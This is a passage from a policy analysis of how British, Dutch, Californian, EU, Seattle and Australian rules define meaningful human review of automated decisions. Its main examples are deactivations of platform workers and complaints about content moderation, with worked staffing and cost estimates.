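This makes the official estimates of automated decision-making look doubtful. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the impact assessment for the draft guidance, estimates that 1% of British businesses, or about 44,000, use it, and 10% of large businesses. It suggests that the share is low because many systems retain some human involvement. Among companies using AI, 84% said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. But these companies, like the employers in the recruitment study, were describing their own checks. If many of those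 checks resemble the glance at a red candidate, far more than 1% of businesses use automated decision-making.

The impact assessment also estimates that reading the new guidance will cost each organisation £111. It gives no figure for reviewers' time, which would cost a large platform far more. The regulator considered specifying which stages of automation include meaningful involvement and reviewing compliance measures more widely. It rejected that option largely because of the work it would take and the burden on smaller organisations. Companies therefore have criteria and examples, but no scale on which to place their own process.

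### The Dutch look at the reviewer's working conditions

The Dutch data protection authority, which later fined Uber, consulted on its guidance in March 2025 and published the final version on 23 July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version covers four areas: human, technology, process and governance. The consultation version, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), has the same four areas and consists largely of questions for organisations to ask themselves. The questions cover not only the reviewer's qualifications but also the screen, the manager and the daily workload.

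The human part is about what a person can add. A misplaced comma may make an ordinary payment look like fraud, and a reviewer would quickly spot the typo. A warehouse worker flagged for clocking in late may have been at the dentist. Reviewers therefore need room to consider facts that the software doesn't have, and sometimes to contact the person concerned. They also need a general understanding of how the software reaches its results. The authority points out that without this understanding, they would essentially have to redo the whole assessment to judge the output.

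Under technology, the authority worries that the screen will push reviewers to agree with the system. A fraud score in red suggests guilt before the reviewer has read anything. A bare score of 0.5 means little to someone who doesn't know what went into it or how other people score. The authority suggests showing the reasons for a score, and adding randomly chosen people to the queue so that reviewers can't assume everyone in it is suspicious.

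The process part covers timing, workload and authority, and distinguishes the formal power to override from the freedom to use it. When Poland's public employment service introduced profiling software, staff read in its handbook that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check corrections and that they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the software. In another of the authority's examples, a manager sees at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct the system.

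The Polish case points to a problem with the usual advice to keep records. If reviewers have to justify only their overrides, agreeing with the software is less work and less risky for them. A company can avoid this by asking for a reason either way. The Dutch authority likewise wants reviewers trained to justify both accepting and rejecting an output.

Governance means that the organisation stays responsible and tests whether the review works. The authority treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation. It also proposes "mystery shopping", in which the company slips deliberately wrong outputs into the queue. Unlike an override rate alone, this can separate careless agreement from justified agreement. If a platform plants 50 false fraud flags, its reviewers are probably reading the files if they catch 45, but probably not if they catch five. The authority warns that monitoring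 can make reviewers less willing to question the software, so a company has to make clear what it will do with the results.

In 2025 the Dutch regulator criticised how the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, used software to select people or returns for checks. According to the Belastingdienst's reply, one concern was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority had not yet been able to show that it did. Uber was in much the same position before the Amsterdam appeal court.

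### Why there is no minimum time

The Dutch authority considers a review less meaningful when the reviewer has less time, but it says "there is no ideal time unit" because the time needed depends on the context. A decision with milder consequences may need less time. The authority advises organisations to go through the process several times with their reviewers to see how long it takes. It also warns that daily quotas and commercial targets can leave reviewers too little time.

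A fixed minimum review time would be easier to enforce, since an inspector could check it against the company's logs. But almost any number would be wrong for most cases. Twenty seconds may be enough to see that an address is missing because it is legally protected, while an hour may be too short to examine a pattern across two hundred trips. Companies would also tend to hire only enough reviewers to meet the minimum, and reviewers who finished easy cases early would have to wait for the required time to pass.

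If a regulator doesn't specify the time per case, a company can first decide how many reviewers it wants to pay for and then call the resulting time "appropriate". The Dutch approach works only if the company measures how long a review takes before it decides on staffing. A platform that has never done this will struggle to explain how it arrived at its time per case.

### Objections to the Dutch guidance

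According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), several unnamed respondents to the consultation asked what legal status the document would have. The press release for the final version, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes it as practical, educational guidance. A company doesn't break the law merely by departing from it, though it may find it harder to show that its review is meaningful.

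Some respondents objected more fundamentally that meaningful intervention is impossible when software relies on complex patterns that nobody can explain. The authority has since come close to this view in draft guidance on a related subject, the right to an explanation. Digital Policy Alert reports that the guidance describes opaque models, such as large neural networks, as impossible to explain adequately at present.

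For human review, this objection seems too strong. A reviewer can find out that the road was closed without knowing why a neural network flagged the trip. But the reviewer then has to investigate the facts from scratch and can use the software only to choose which cases to look at. Opaque software therefore makes meaningful review more expensive, which is a problem for a company that bought it to save labour.

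Other respondents thought the software shouldn't give the reviewer a finished decision. At a ride-hailing platform, it could present the unusual trips and leave the conclusion to a person. This would probably reduce the score's influence on the reviewer, although someone who receives only suspicious-looking trips can still guess the software's assessment.

Respondents also feared that organisations would blame individual reviewers for mistakes caused by design or management. The presence of a reviewer could then make the system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. The consultation version had tried to prevent this by saying that reviewers should be free to overrule the software without being punished for an honest mistake, while the organisation still checks the quality of their work. Employees may find it difficult to tell a quality check from the start of a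 disciplinary procedure.

### California's three conditions

California's privacy agency, the CPPA, wrote a much shorter test. Companies must comply with its rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" from 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and a company avoids them if there is enough "human involvement". Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes three conditions for this involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

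Earlier drafts were much broader. In 2023 the agency proposed covering systems that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part". A later draft covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, as the National Law Review reported. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), objected that the agency was exceeding its powers, and wanted the right to opt out to apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the agency not to overregulate, according to StateScoop. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025.

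Like the Court of Justice's reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the abandoned "key factor" test looked at how much a decision depended on the score. It would have covered decisions made by a careful reviewer who gave the score a lot of weight, so a company would have gained little by employing one. Under the final test, companies do benefit from adding a reviewer, but unfortunately they benefit even if they choose the cheapest one who arguably meets the three conditions.

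That reviewer may be fairly expensive to employ. The National Law Review expects the work to fall on relatively "high-up" staff, because the reviewer needs real authority. A platform could give that authority to ordinary staff instead, but it would then have to accept that junior employees can let a suspected fraudster keep driving.

### The criteria side by side

| | Britain (draft) | Netherlands | California |
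|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Discretion and authority to change the decision | The same, with freedom to use it in practice | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Competence | Understands the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Understands the software in general and can make the decision | Can interpret and use the output |
| Information | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | All relevant factors, including some the software lacks | The output and any other relevant information |
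| Time | No figure | Enough for the case, but no fixed minimum | No figure |
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect | Before the final decision, and preferably not only at the end | When making the decision |
| If the review falls short | Software may usually decide, with safeguards | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Extra duties, such as notices and appeals |

The row on information matters most for an innocent driver. Read literally, the British criterion covers only the data on which the decision was based, which may not show that a road was closed. The ICO is clearer about reviews after a complaint, when the reviewer must also consider any evidence the driver provides. A British driver might therefore be able to mention the closed road only after losing access to the app. The British list isn't exhaustive, so the final guidance could easily fix this.

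### Forty seconds, a score and an approve button

Suppose a fraud reviewer at a ride-hailing platform sees a driver's name, a risk score of 87 out of 100 and a large button marked "approve". The platform expects 90 cases an hour, which leaves 40 seconds for each. Company policy gives the reviewer full power to override the score, but the override form takes four minutes to fill in. Assume that blocking the driver counts as a significant decision in Britain, the Netherlands and California.

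Under the British draft, the review comes at the right time and the reviewer has formal authority, but the review fails because the reviewer can't take into account trips that the screen doesn't show. The Act supports the same conclusion, since the score is a form of profiling and the decision is based almost entirely on it. This driver is in the same position as the red job candidates, except that the hiring manager could have opened their answers.

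The Dutch authority would probably find more wrong with it. The score appears without context, and the large button encourages reviewers to agree. Reviewers can override the software, but each override uses up the time for six cases, so a reviewer who does so too often will miss the hourly target.

The review also fails the Californian test. The reviewer could learn to interpret the score and has formal authority, but hasn't analysed any other relevant information. Adding a link to the driver's trips wouldn't be enough unless the reviewer also analysed them.

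The 40 seconds only start to matter once the platform improves the screen. Suppose it adds the 12 suspicious trips, with maps, and a message from the driver. The reviewer would then have about three seconds per trip and no time for the message. Spending 15 seconds on each trip and another minute on the message and the reasons for the decision would take four minutes. None of the regulators requires four minutes, but for a case like this they all require work that can't be done in 40 seconds. A simpler case, such as a profile photo that plainly shows someone else, might well fit within that time.

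At a million cases a year, spending four minutes on each case instead of 40 seconds raises the work from about 11,000 hours to 67,000, or from seven full-time reviewers to 40.

The original reviewer, with only the score and the button, would pass the test that the same British Act sets for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An approve button and a power to override give the reviewer that opportunity, even if they never look at a trip. The ordinary rule could easily have meant the same if it did not include the word "meaningful".

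A British platform that fails the test could reasonably stop paying for the 40-second reviews and spend the money on handling complaints. If 2% of a million people complain, the same 11,000 hours would give each of them about 33 minutes of a reviewer's time. Half an hour from someone who reads the file would help them far more than 40 seconds from someone who sees a score. But they would be locked out while they waited, and wrongly blocked drivers who never complained would get no review. A platform in the Netherlands could make this change only under one of the exceptions in Article 22.

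## Laws that require a person to decide on platform workers' accounts

Article 22 leaves platforms three exceptions, but EU legislators have removed them for the accounts of people who work through apps. Under the Platform Work Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software may not restrict, suspend or close such an account on its own. The directive requires member states to pass national laws to carry it out, and the deadline was 2 December 2026. Seattle and Australia have written their own rules on deactivation, which put more emphasis on warning workers and showing them the evidence.

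### What software may no longer decide

Article 10(5) of the directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that is equally harmful. The article has no exception for consent, contracts or emergencies, so a platform can't let software block a driver first and review the case later. It also protects the self-employed, which matters because platforms usually treat their workers as freelancers.

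Under the GDPR, the first question is whether software alone made the decision, and if it did, the company can still claim an exception. The directive drops that test. Legislators listed the most harmful decisions and required that a person make them.

The list of decisions that require a person may be longer than it looks, because the directive's preamble defines restricting an account as any limitation on someone's ability to work through it, including their access to assignments. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a 2020 ruling from Bologna against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system had cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. That seems to fit the definition. But if every change in a courier's ranking also counted as a restriction, a platform that re-ranks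 10,000 couriers a week would need 520,000 human decisions a year, which legislators can hardly have intended. Courts will probably have to distinguish ordinary ranking from penalties aimed at particular workers.

### Would a token human be enough?

The directive doesn't use the word "meaningful". Article 10(5) requires "a human being" but doesn't mention training, time or authority. Elsewhere in the same article, the drafters required the staff who oversee the software to have competence, training and authority, and in Article 11 they required the same of the contact person who talks to workers. A platform's lawyer could argue that they left these words out of Article 10(5) on purpose, so any employee would satisfy it.

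That argument is probably wrong. Someone who confirms whatever the software proposes hasn't made a decision in any ordinary sense. The preamble also presents the rule as an addition to the GDPR, under which regulators already treat a token reviewer as no reviewer, and it would be strange if the stricter law accepted less. Data protection authorities will enforce the rule as far as it concerns personal data, with fines up to the GDPR's maximum, and they will probably apply their existing guidance on token review.

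So courts will still have to find out what the employee looked at and whether the result could have been different. But if the employee only clicked, a platform will no longer be able to rely on an exception, because there isn't one. Workers should also find it easier to get evidence than the Amsterdam drivers did, since national courts must be able to order a platform to disclose its files, including confidential ones.

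The directive sets a minimum, so national legislators could settle this question themselves, rather than leave it to the courts, by adding "with the competence and authority to decide otherwise" to their own laws.

### Staff who can say no to the software

The rest of Article 10 is about system oversight, in which people monitor the software as a whole. At least every two years, a platform must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how individual decisions made or supported by its systems affect workers. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, and may have to change the system or stop using it.

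Two years can pass between evaluations, while a company may update its software every week. A rating threshold that wrongly closes accounts could stay in use for many months before the next evaluation is due, although the platform also has a general duty to oversee its systems in between.

The platform must employ enough people for this work and give them the authority to override automated decisions. It may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing their job. Such a rule might have reassured the staff of the Polish employment service. The protection covers staff charged with "oversight and evaluation", and the directive doesn't make clear whether that includes an employee who decides on individual accounts all day. The protection should cover that employee, who has the most occasions to disagree with the software. The rule is harder to apply when a reviewer misses an hourly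 target because overriding takes longer than agreeing, since the employer will say the penalty is for slowness.

### Explanations, reasons and a second look

Article 11 of the directive gives workers a right to an explanation, spoken or written, of any significant decision that software made or supported. The Amsterdam driver lost the right to an explanation because Uber had interviewed them, but would have kept it under the directive, which also covers decisions that software only supported.

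The platform must also provide a contact person who can discuss the facts and the reasons with the worker. For the most serious decisions, including suspensions and refusals to pay for completed work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise, substantiated reply. The British draft guidance allows a month or more for human intervention.

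Article 11 is headed "Human review", but its paragraph on reviews mentions only the platform, not a person. It also does not require a different reviewer, so a platform could return the file to the employee who closed the account, who would have to admit a mistake to reverse the decision.

The deadline for correcting an unlawful decision is also odd. Read literally, the article requires the platform to correct the decision within two weeks of making it, which can be before its reply to a request for review is due. If a platform closes a driver's account on 1 March and the driver asks for a review on 10 March, the reply is due by 24 March, but an unlawful closure would have to be corrected by 15 March. National laws could usefully fix this.

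Article 11 also excludes "business users", who offer goods or services to consumers through an online platform in a professional capacity. A separate 2019 EU regulation covers their complaints. Platforms that have always insisted their drivers are independent businesses may well invoke this exclusion, but they would still need a person to take the decision, because Article 10(5) contains no such exclusion.

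### Foodinho: two orders in three years

In 2021, before the directive existed, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery platform Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho scored its riders, and the score determined who could book shifts first. The Garante found that riders had no procedure for obtaining human intervention, giving their side or contesting decisions, including decisions that shut some of them out of work. It ordered Foodinho to create such a procedure, to check that the data behind the scores were accurate and relevant, and to prevent customers' feedback from leading to discrimination. The company had 60 days to start and a further 90 to finish changing its algorithms.

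The Garante opened a new investigation after a young rider died in a road accident during a delivery in 2022. After the death, Foodinho's system had sent the rider a message that it had deactivated the account for a breach of the terms. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €5 million over its handling of the data of more than 35,000 riders. It found that the company still used automated scoring and order allocation without giving riders a proper way to reach a human. It ordered Foodinho to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account, and banned it from processing riders' biometric data.

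A competent person would have stopped that message within seconds, however accurate the software usually was. The case also shows that an order achieves little if nobody checks for three years whether the company has followed it. Under the directive, platforms have to send workers' representatives an evaluation every two years, which would at least give someone outside the company a regular reason to ask whether it is complying.

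### Four countries on time

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report on a survey by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli report that France had announced it would be late, and that Germany and Denmark had not published a draft by the start of December. Kowalik (2026) notes in *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej* that a draft appeared in Poland only in the autumn.

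The delay matters because a driver normally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Germany passes its law, a driver in Berlin who is suspended by software has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR instead. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its late whistleblower law.

Some unions are worried about the laws as well as the delay, and warn that other countries plan to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The directive forbids governments from using it to justify lowering existing protection.

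### Seattle: two weeks' notice and the evidence

Seattle's ordinance, in force since January 2025, protects people who work for large app companies, mainly in delivery. Mondaq's *Additional Protections for Seattle App-Based Workers Take Effect on January 1, 2025* puts the threshold at 250 workers worldwide. According to the Fair Work Center (2025), a local workers' organisation, a company must in most cases give 14 days' notice before it deactivates a worker's account, and the notice must identify the specific incident. The company must also give the worker the records behind the decision, and its grounds must be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations.

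According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, workers have 90 days to challenge a deactivation through the company's own procedure. They can sue once the company first responds, or 14 days after the challenge if it hasn't responded, so a company gains very little time by ignoring complaints.

During the 14-day notice period, a Seattle courier can keep earning while preparing a defence, whereas workers usually have to contest a deactivation after it takes effect. The courier can also compare the company's records with their own, which may help more than a second opinion from an anonymous reviewer.

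Until 31 May 2027 the city's labour office may check only whether the company followed the procedure, such as giving notice and handing over records, and not whether its reason was permissible. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*, 249 workers had asked the office about the law by March 2026. Its staff had helped more than 30 of them get back onto an app, and had made companies repeat the process correctly in more than 20 cases. These figures are weak evidence of how often companies are wrong, because many of the 249 may only have wanted information and the office doesn't see disputes that workers settle with the company. Companies must also send the city aggregated data every quarter, which should eventually provide better evidence.

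### Australia: a person considers the reply

Australia's rules apply to workers who have used a platform regularly for at least six months. An average of 60 paid hours a month is enough, not counting time spent waiting for jobs. The Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024) set out the procedure that platforms have had to follow since February 2025, and the government amended it in June 2026. As first made, the code has these steps:

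1. The platform sends a written warning that explains the problem and gives the worker a reasonable time to put it right.
2. If the problem continues, the platform sends a preliminary notice. The worker can reply and ask to talk to a representative of the company.
3. A human representative must consider the reply and any discussion. The platform then makes whatever further inquiries the reply reasonably calls for.
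4. The platform restores access or sends a final notice with its reasons.

The code sets no deadline in days for any of this and requires only a "reasonable" time. A platform may also suspend the worker from the second step onwards, and even before it sends the preliminary notice. The platform can skip the warning if, for instance, it reasonably suspects fraud or a danger to safety, and a passenger's complaint can be reason enough.

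The code doesn't clearly require a person to look at anything if the worker doesn't respond, because the representative only has to consider the worker's response "if any". The platform's reason also counts as established if a complaint would justify deactivation when true and the worker has not answered it adequately. Software could presumably suspend a courier, send the notice, wait for the deadline and close the account. The European directive would require a person to take that decision even if the courier stayed silent.

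The procedure doesn't apply to serious misconduct. Uber relied on this exemption before the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, after removing a driver accused of sexually inappropriate behaviour, which the driver denied. The exemption is understandable, but it means that the most serious accusations go through fewer checks than others before a driver is removed, and the tribunal can test them only after the driver has lost the work.

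Using more people may also, unexpectedly, exempt a company from the law. In a case about a transcription business, the Commission considered whether its online system was a "digital labour platform". Business Chamber Queensland's *The human touch* (2026) concludes that a business may fall outside the definition if humans intervene in allocating the work. Its workers would then have no protection against unfair deactivation. The European definition is harder to avoid because it includes platforms whose software merely supports such decisions.

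### What the tribunal found when it looked

The Commission can reinstate workers and order back pay. It first ordered back pay in September 2025, for Mohammad Shareed Hotak, an Uber driver in Adelaide. Hotak had reported an assault by passengers, who falsely accused Hotak in turn. Uber kept the account closed for two months, which the Commission called "plainly unfair", according to ACTU's *Uber ordered to pay lost wages in first-ever unfair deactivation case* (2025). Uber had argued that the Commission couldn't order lost pay. The Transport Workers' Union's *Fair Work Commission Orders Lost Pay in Landmark Victory* (2025) quotes the Commission's reply that, without such orders, Uber could reactivate workers during proceedings and "deny meaningful redress".

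In May 2026 the Commission ordered Uber to reinstate a driver who had been the subject of several complaints about phone use and dangerous driving. *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* (Sadler, 2026) reports that the Commission found Uber had told the driver too little about the allegations and had not properly investigated them. A person may well have read the driver's reply, as the code requires, but a reply to vague allegations gives a reviewer little to check.

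Platforms also win some cases. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* summarises one in which an Uber Eats courier received a preliminary notice on 22 October 2025, after three complaints about the courier's driving, and lost access a week later. The Commission found that Uber had followed the code.

### Safety, fraud, cost and delay

Uber's most serious objection concerns passenger safety. In September 2026 the Commission ordered it to reinstate a driver whom three passengers, within four months, had accused of speeding while using a phone. According to Uber's records, the driver was travelling at 89 km/h in a 40 km/h zone on one of these trips. The commissioner, Stephen Crawford, found the raw driving data inadequate, gave weight to the fact that the passengers had not appeared as witnesses, and thought it conceivable that they had simply disliked the driver. Uber appealed. Nicole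 Ashcroft, its head of safety, said that platforms must be able to act on safety reports and patterns of concerning behaviour (So, 2026, *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety*).

Uber has a point. Independent reports of similar behaviour from three strangers are fairly good evidence, even if none of them wants to appear at a hearing. Few passengers would give up a day to testify about a taxi ride, and some would be afraid to. If a platform can remove a driver only when passengers testify, it will sometimes have to let a dangerous driver keep working.

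Michael Kaine of the Transport Workers' Union replied that Uber should invest in "proper human-led processes instead of algorithms". That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a careful human reviewer would have had the same three anonymous complaints and disputed speed data. Crawford's criticism of the data is more useful. Uber could keep the raw location data for every trip that leads to a complaint and show it to the reviewer, the driver and, if necessary, the tribunal. That would protect passengers from speeding drivers and drivers from invented complaints, without anyone having to identify the passenger.

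Uber says it tries to give drivers enough detail to respond without letting them work out who complained, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*. The Australian code lets platforms withhold information that could endanger someone. The risk is real, since a driver who has just taken a lone passenger home knows the address. Withholding information is reasonable when the complaint alleges assault, but much less so when it concerns a late delivery, because the worker can't respond without knowing the date and the order.

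In fraud cases, by contrast, a delay mostly costs money. EU legislators did recognise one kind of fraud that harms more than the platform's finances. In the directive's preamble, they describe people who rent their accounts to undocumented migrants or minors, and call for reliable identity checks. Software can carry out those checks and alert staff, but it can't close the account. Platforms that want to block accounts immediately therefore need someone on duty at night, whereas in Australia they can suspend the account first.

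Having a person decide on accounts probably adds little to the cost of each order. Seattle charges companies a fee of 10 cents for each order that its rules cover. If a reviewer costs an assumed $40 an hour, another 10 cents per order would pay for an hour's review of one account for every 400 orders. Platforms are unlikely to close accounts nearly that often, because they would soon run out of couriers. Small companies have fewer orders over which to spread the cost of trained staff, which may explain Seattle's threshold. The directive's preamble also says governments should avoid placing unnecessary burdens on small and medium-sized firms.

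Unions and campaigners weigh these costs against the number of workers who turn out to have done nothing wrong. Nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for the organisation, report that nearly half of those workers were later cleared. In New York, the Independent Drivers Guild says its appeals process got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in one year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Uber couldn't confirm the number. The Guild presumably doesn't open hopeless cases, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey, so the true error rate across all deactivations is surely lower. Even if only one deactivation in ten were wrong, a platform that closed 10,000 accounts a year would put 1,000 people out of work by mistake.

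## Content moderation complaints under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on how online platforms handle content, lets software remove TikTok users' posts and suspend their accounts by itself, whereas the Platform Work Directive requires a person to decide before a platform closes a courier's account. Under the DSA, a platform has to involve its staff only once a user complains, and even then lawyers disagree about whether anyone must read the complaint.

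### How a post comes down

Facebook uses three kinds of technology to find violations, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Rate limits stop accounts from posting at the speed of a bot. Matching software recognises copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. Artificial intelligence assesses posts that nobody has reviewed. It can leave a post up, show it to fewer people, remove it or pass it to a reviewer. A post moves up the reviewers' queue if the possible violation is severe or if the post is spreading fast.

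In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of unpaid content in the EU, 19.3 million (81%) of them automatically. The automated share was over 99% for spam, 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Excluding spam, the overall share was 66%. Unlike a spam link, the words "I'll kill you" change meaning with context and may be a threat or a joke between brothers.

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today.

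The platform must then send the user a statement of reasons that mentions any use of automation. It also files a copy, without personal data, in a public database run by the European Commission. In one entry from May 2026, TikTok removed a post for harassment and bullying and wrote, "We have used automated measures in making this decision" (European Commission, *Statement of reason details*, 2026). The explanation before that sentence identifies the rule and describes TikTok's general policy, but the user may have to guess which words broke the rule.

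A user who disagrees with a moderation decision has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and so does someone who reported a post that the platform left up. If the complaint shows that the decision was unjustified, the platform must reverse it. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body or to court.

The public database should show how often a person took part in the original decision. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared it with eight large platforms' own reports on the second half of 2025 and found that the two often conflicted. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked almost all its entries as involving no automation, although it had reportedly dealt with nearly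 all of them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

### Does anyone have to read the complaint?

Article 20(6) of the DSA, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires a platform to have "appropriately qualified staff" supervise its decisions on complaints. The platform may not leave those decisions to software alone. Software may therefore sort complaints, collect evidence and suggest an answer. There is disagreement about what the staff have to do.

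On a case-by-case reading, a person must review every complaint before the platform answers it. The ban on purely automated means applies to "the decisions", and the previous paragraph of the article shows that these are the reasoned decisions sent to individual complainants. If software rejects a complaint that no person has seen, software alone seems to have decided it, even if an expert closely monitors the system as a whole.

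On a supervisory reading, staff only have to oversee the process. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman defend this view in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They argue that "supervision" can mean a higher-level role than examining each case. They also cite the DSA's preamble, which applies the phrase "subject to human review" to complaint-handling systems, not individual complaints. Griffin and Stallman expect that moderators who had to examine every case would mostly rubber-stamp the software's decisions, so they would rather have experts review samples and improve the software.

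The case-by-case reading seems to fit the article better. If supervision were enough, legislators would hardly have needed to forbid purely automated decisions as well, and a preamble can help interpret an article but can't remove one of its requirements. Still, this reading may require very little in practice. Article 20(6) doesn't say how long a person must spend on a complaint or what they must review. A platform could try to comply by having someone glance at each complaint, unless courts apply the GDPR's rule against token involvement.

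A platform might also have a person decide once and apply the result to identical cases. Facebook already does this with reports of illegal content. It reviews these reports manually, but when several people report the same content, it applies the original decision to the duplicates. If 5,000 users complain about the removal of the same meme, one careful decision is probably better than 5,000 quick ones. The method is riskier for a terrorist video, because a supporter may share it as propaganda and a journalist may share it as news.

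The GDPR may entitle users with a lot to lose to human review, whatever Article 20(6) of the DSA means. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Losing a channel that provides their income probably meets that test, though losing a comment rarely does. When Article 22 applies, the platform needs an exception. It might argue that the DSA is an EU law authorising automated moderation, but the Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that such a law must give people a right to human intervention. The platform would therefore still have to provide a human reviewer.

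Griffin and Stallman would also treat accounts differently from posts. They think someone who loses all access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a human customer service representative and communicate with them, with narrow exceptions such as spam. The two readings therefore differ much more over deleted comments than over closed accounts.

### How often platforms change their minds

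Large platforms used to report their moderation in different formats, which made comparison difficult. They now use a common template, and the first reports in that format were due in February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). By Maynard's count in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the original decisions. Since the DSA began to apply, users have appealed 165 million decisions, and platforms have reversed 30% of them (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026).

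These reversal rates can be much higher than the platforms' error rates if users complain more often about wrong decisions than about right ones. Facebook reports a precision of 96% for its automated moderation, meaning that 96% of the violations its software identifies are real. That can be consistent with its reversal rate of 30%. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 40 of them wrongly. If half of those 40 users complain, but only 5% of the other 960, the platform receives 20 justified complaints and 48 unjustified ones. A careful reviewer would then reverse 20 of the 68 decisions, or 29%.

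The complaint rates in this example are invented, but people are surely more likely to complain if they did nothing wrong. In the example, 20 posts that broke no rules also stay down, because review happens only on request and nobody complained.

The reversal rates rule out a sham review in which every original decision is confirmed. But they don't prove that a person was involved, because the platform could be running a slower and more accurate model on the complaints.

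YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users complained about, compared with 46.2% at TikTok. YouTube's removals may be more accurate, its users may complain more readily, or its reviewers may be less willing to disagree with the original decision. Finding out would require re-examining a sample of the cases. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in those six months, more than 90% of the total for all very large platforms. The DSA allows such suspensions for people who repeatedly abuse the complaint system. But if the original reviews were careless, some of the suspended users may have been repeating a valid objection.

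### Ten seconds or five minutes

Suppose a platform receives a million complaints a month and has a person look at each one. At 10 seconds per complaint, this takes about 2,800 hours a month. If each reviewer has 120 productive hours a month after breaks, training and leave, the platform needs 23 reviewers. At five minutes per complaint, it needs 694 reviewers to cover about 83,000 hours. Assuming a reviewer's time costs €30 an hour, each complaint costs about 8 cents to review at the faster pace and €2.50 at the slower one.

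The table applies the same assumptions to four platforms. The complaint counts and reversal rates come from Maynard's tally for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Complaints in six months | Decisions reversed | Reviewers at 10 seconds | Reviewers at 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% | 59 | 1,784 |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 39.9% | 33 | 1,003 |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% | 27 | 812 |
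| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30.1% | 26 | 768 |

Having a person review every complaint would be expensive but possible. Griffin and Stallman argue that it is impractical for humans to review every contested decision, citing YouTube's removal of 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in one three-month period. But very few of those removals lead to a complaint, and only the complaints need a reviewer. TikTok had about 3,700 moderators for the EU in late 2025, and spending five minutes on every complaint would have occupied nearly half of them.

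A stronger version of their objection is that moderators have other work to do, including reviewing posts that software can't judge and handling reports of illegal content, and that more people would complain if they expected someone to listen. If the number of complaints doubled, TikTok would need almost its entire moderation staff to handle them at five minutes each.

Few platforms would need five minutes for every complaint, though. Ten seconds may be enough to recognise a copy of a known scam, but not to watch a four-minute video. If a platform spent 10 seconds on 90% of a million complaints and five minutes on the remaining 10%, it would need about 90 reviewers. It could reserve the longer reviews for complaints about closed accounts and posts whose meaning depends on context. The danger is that software would sort the complaints, and those it misclassified as easy would get only ten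 seconds.

### Quasi-automation, then and now

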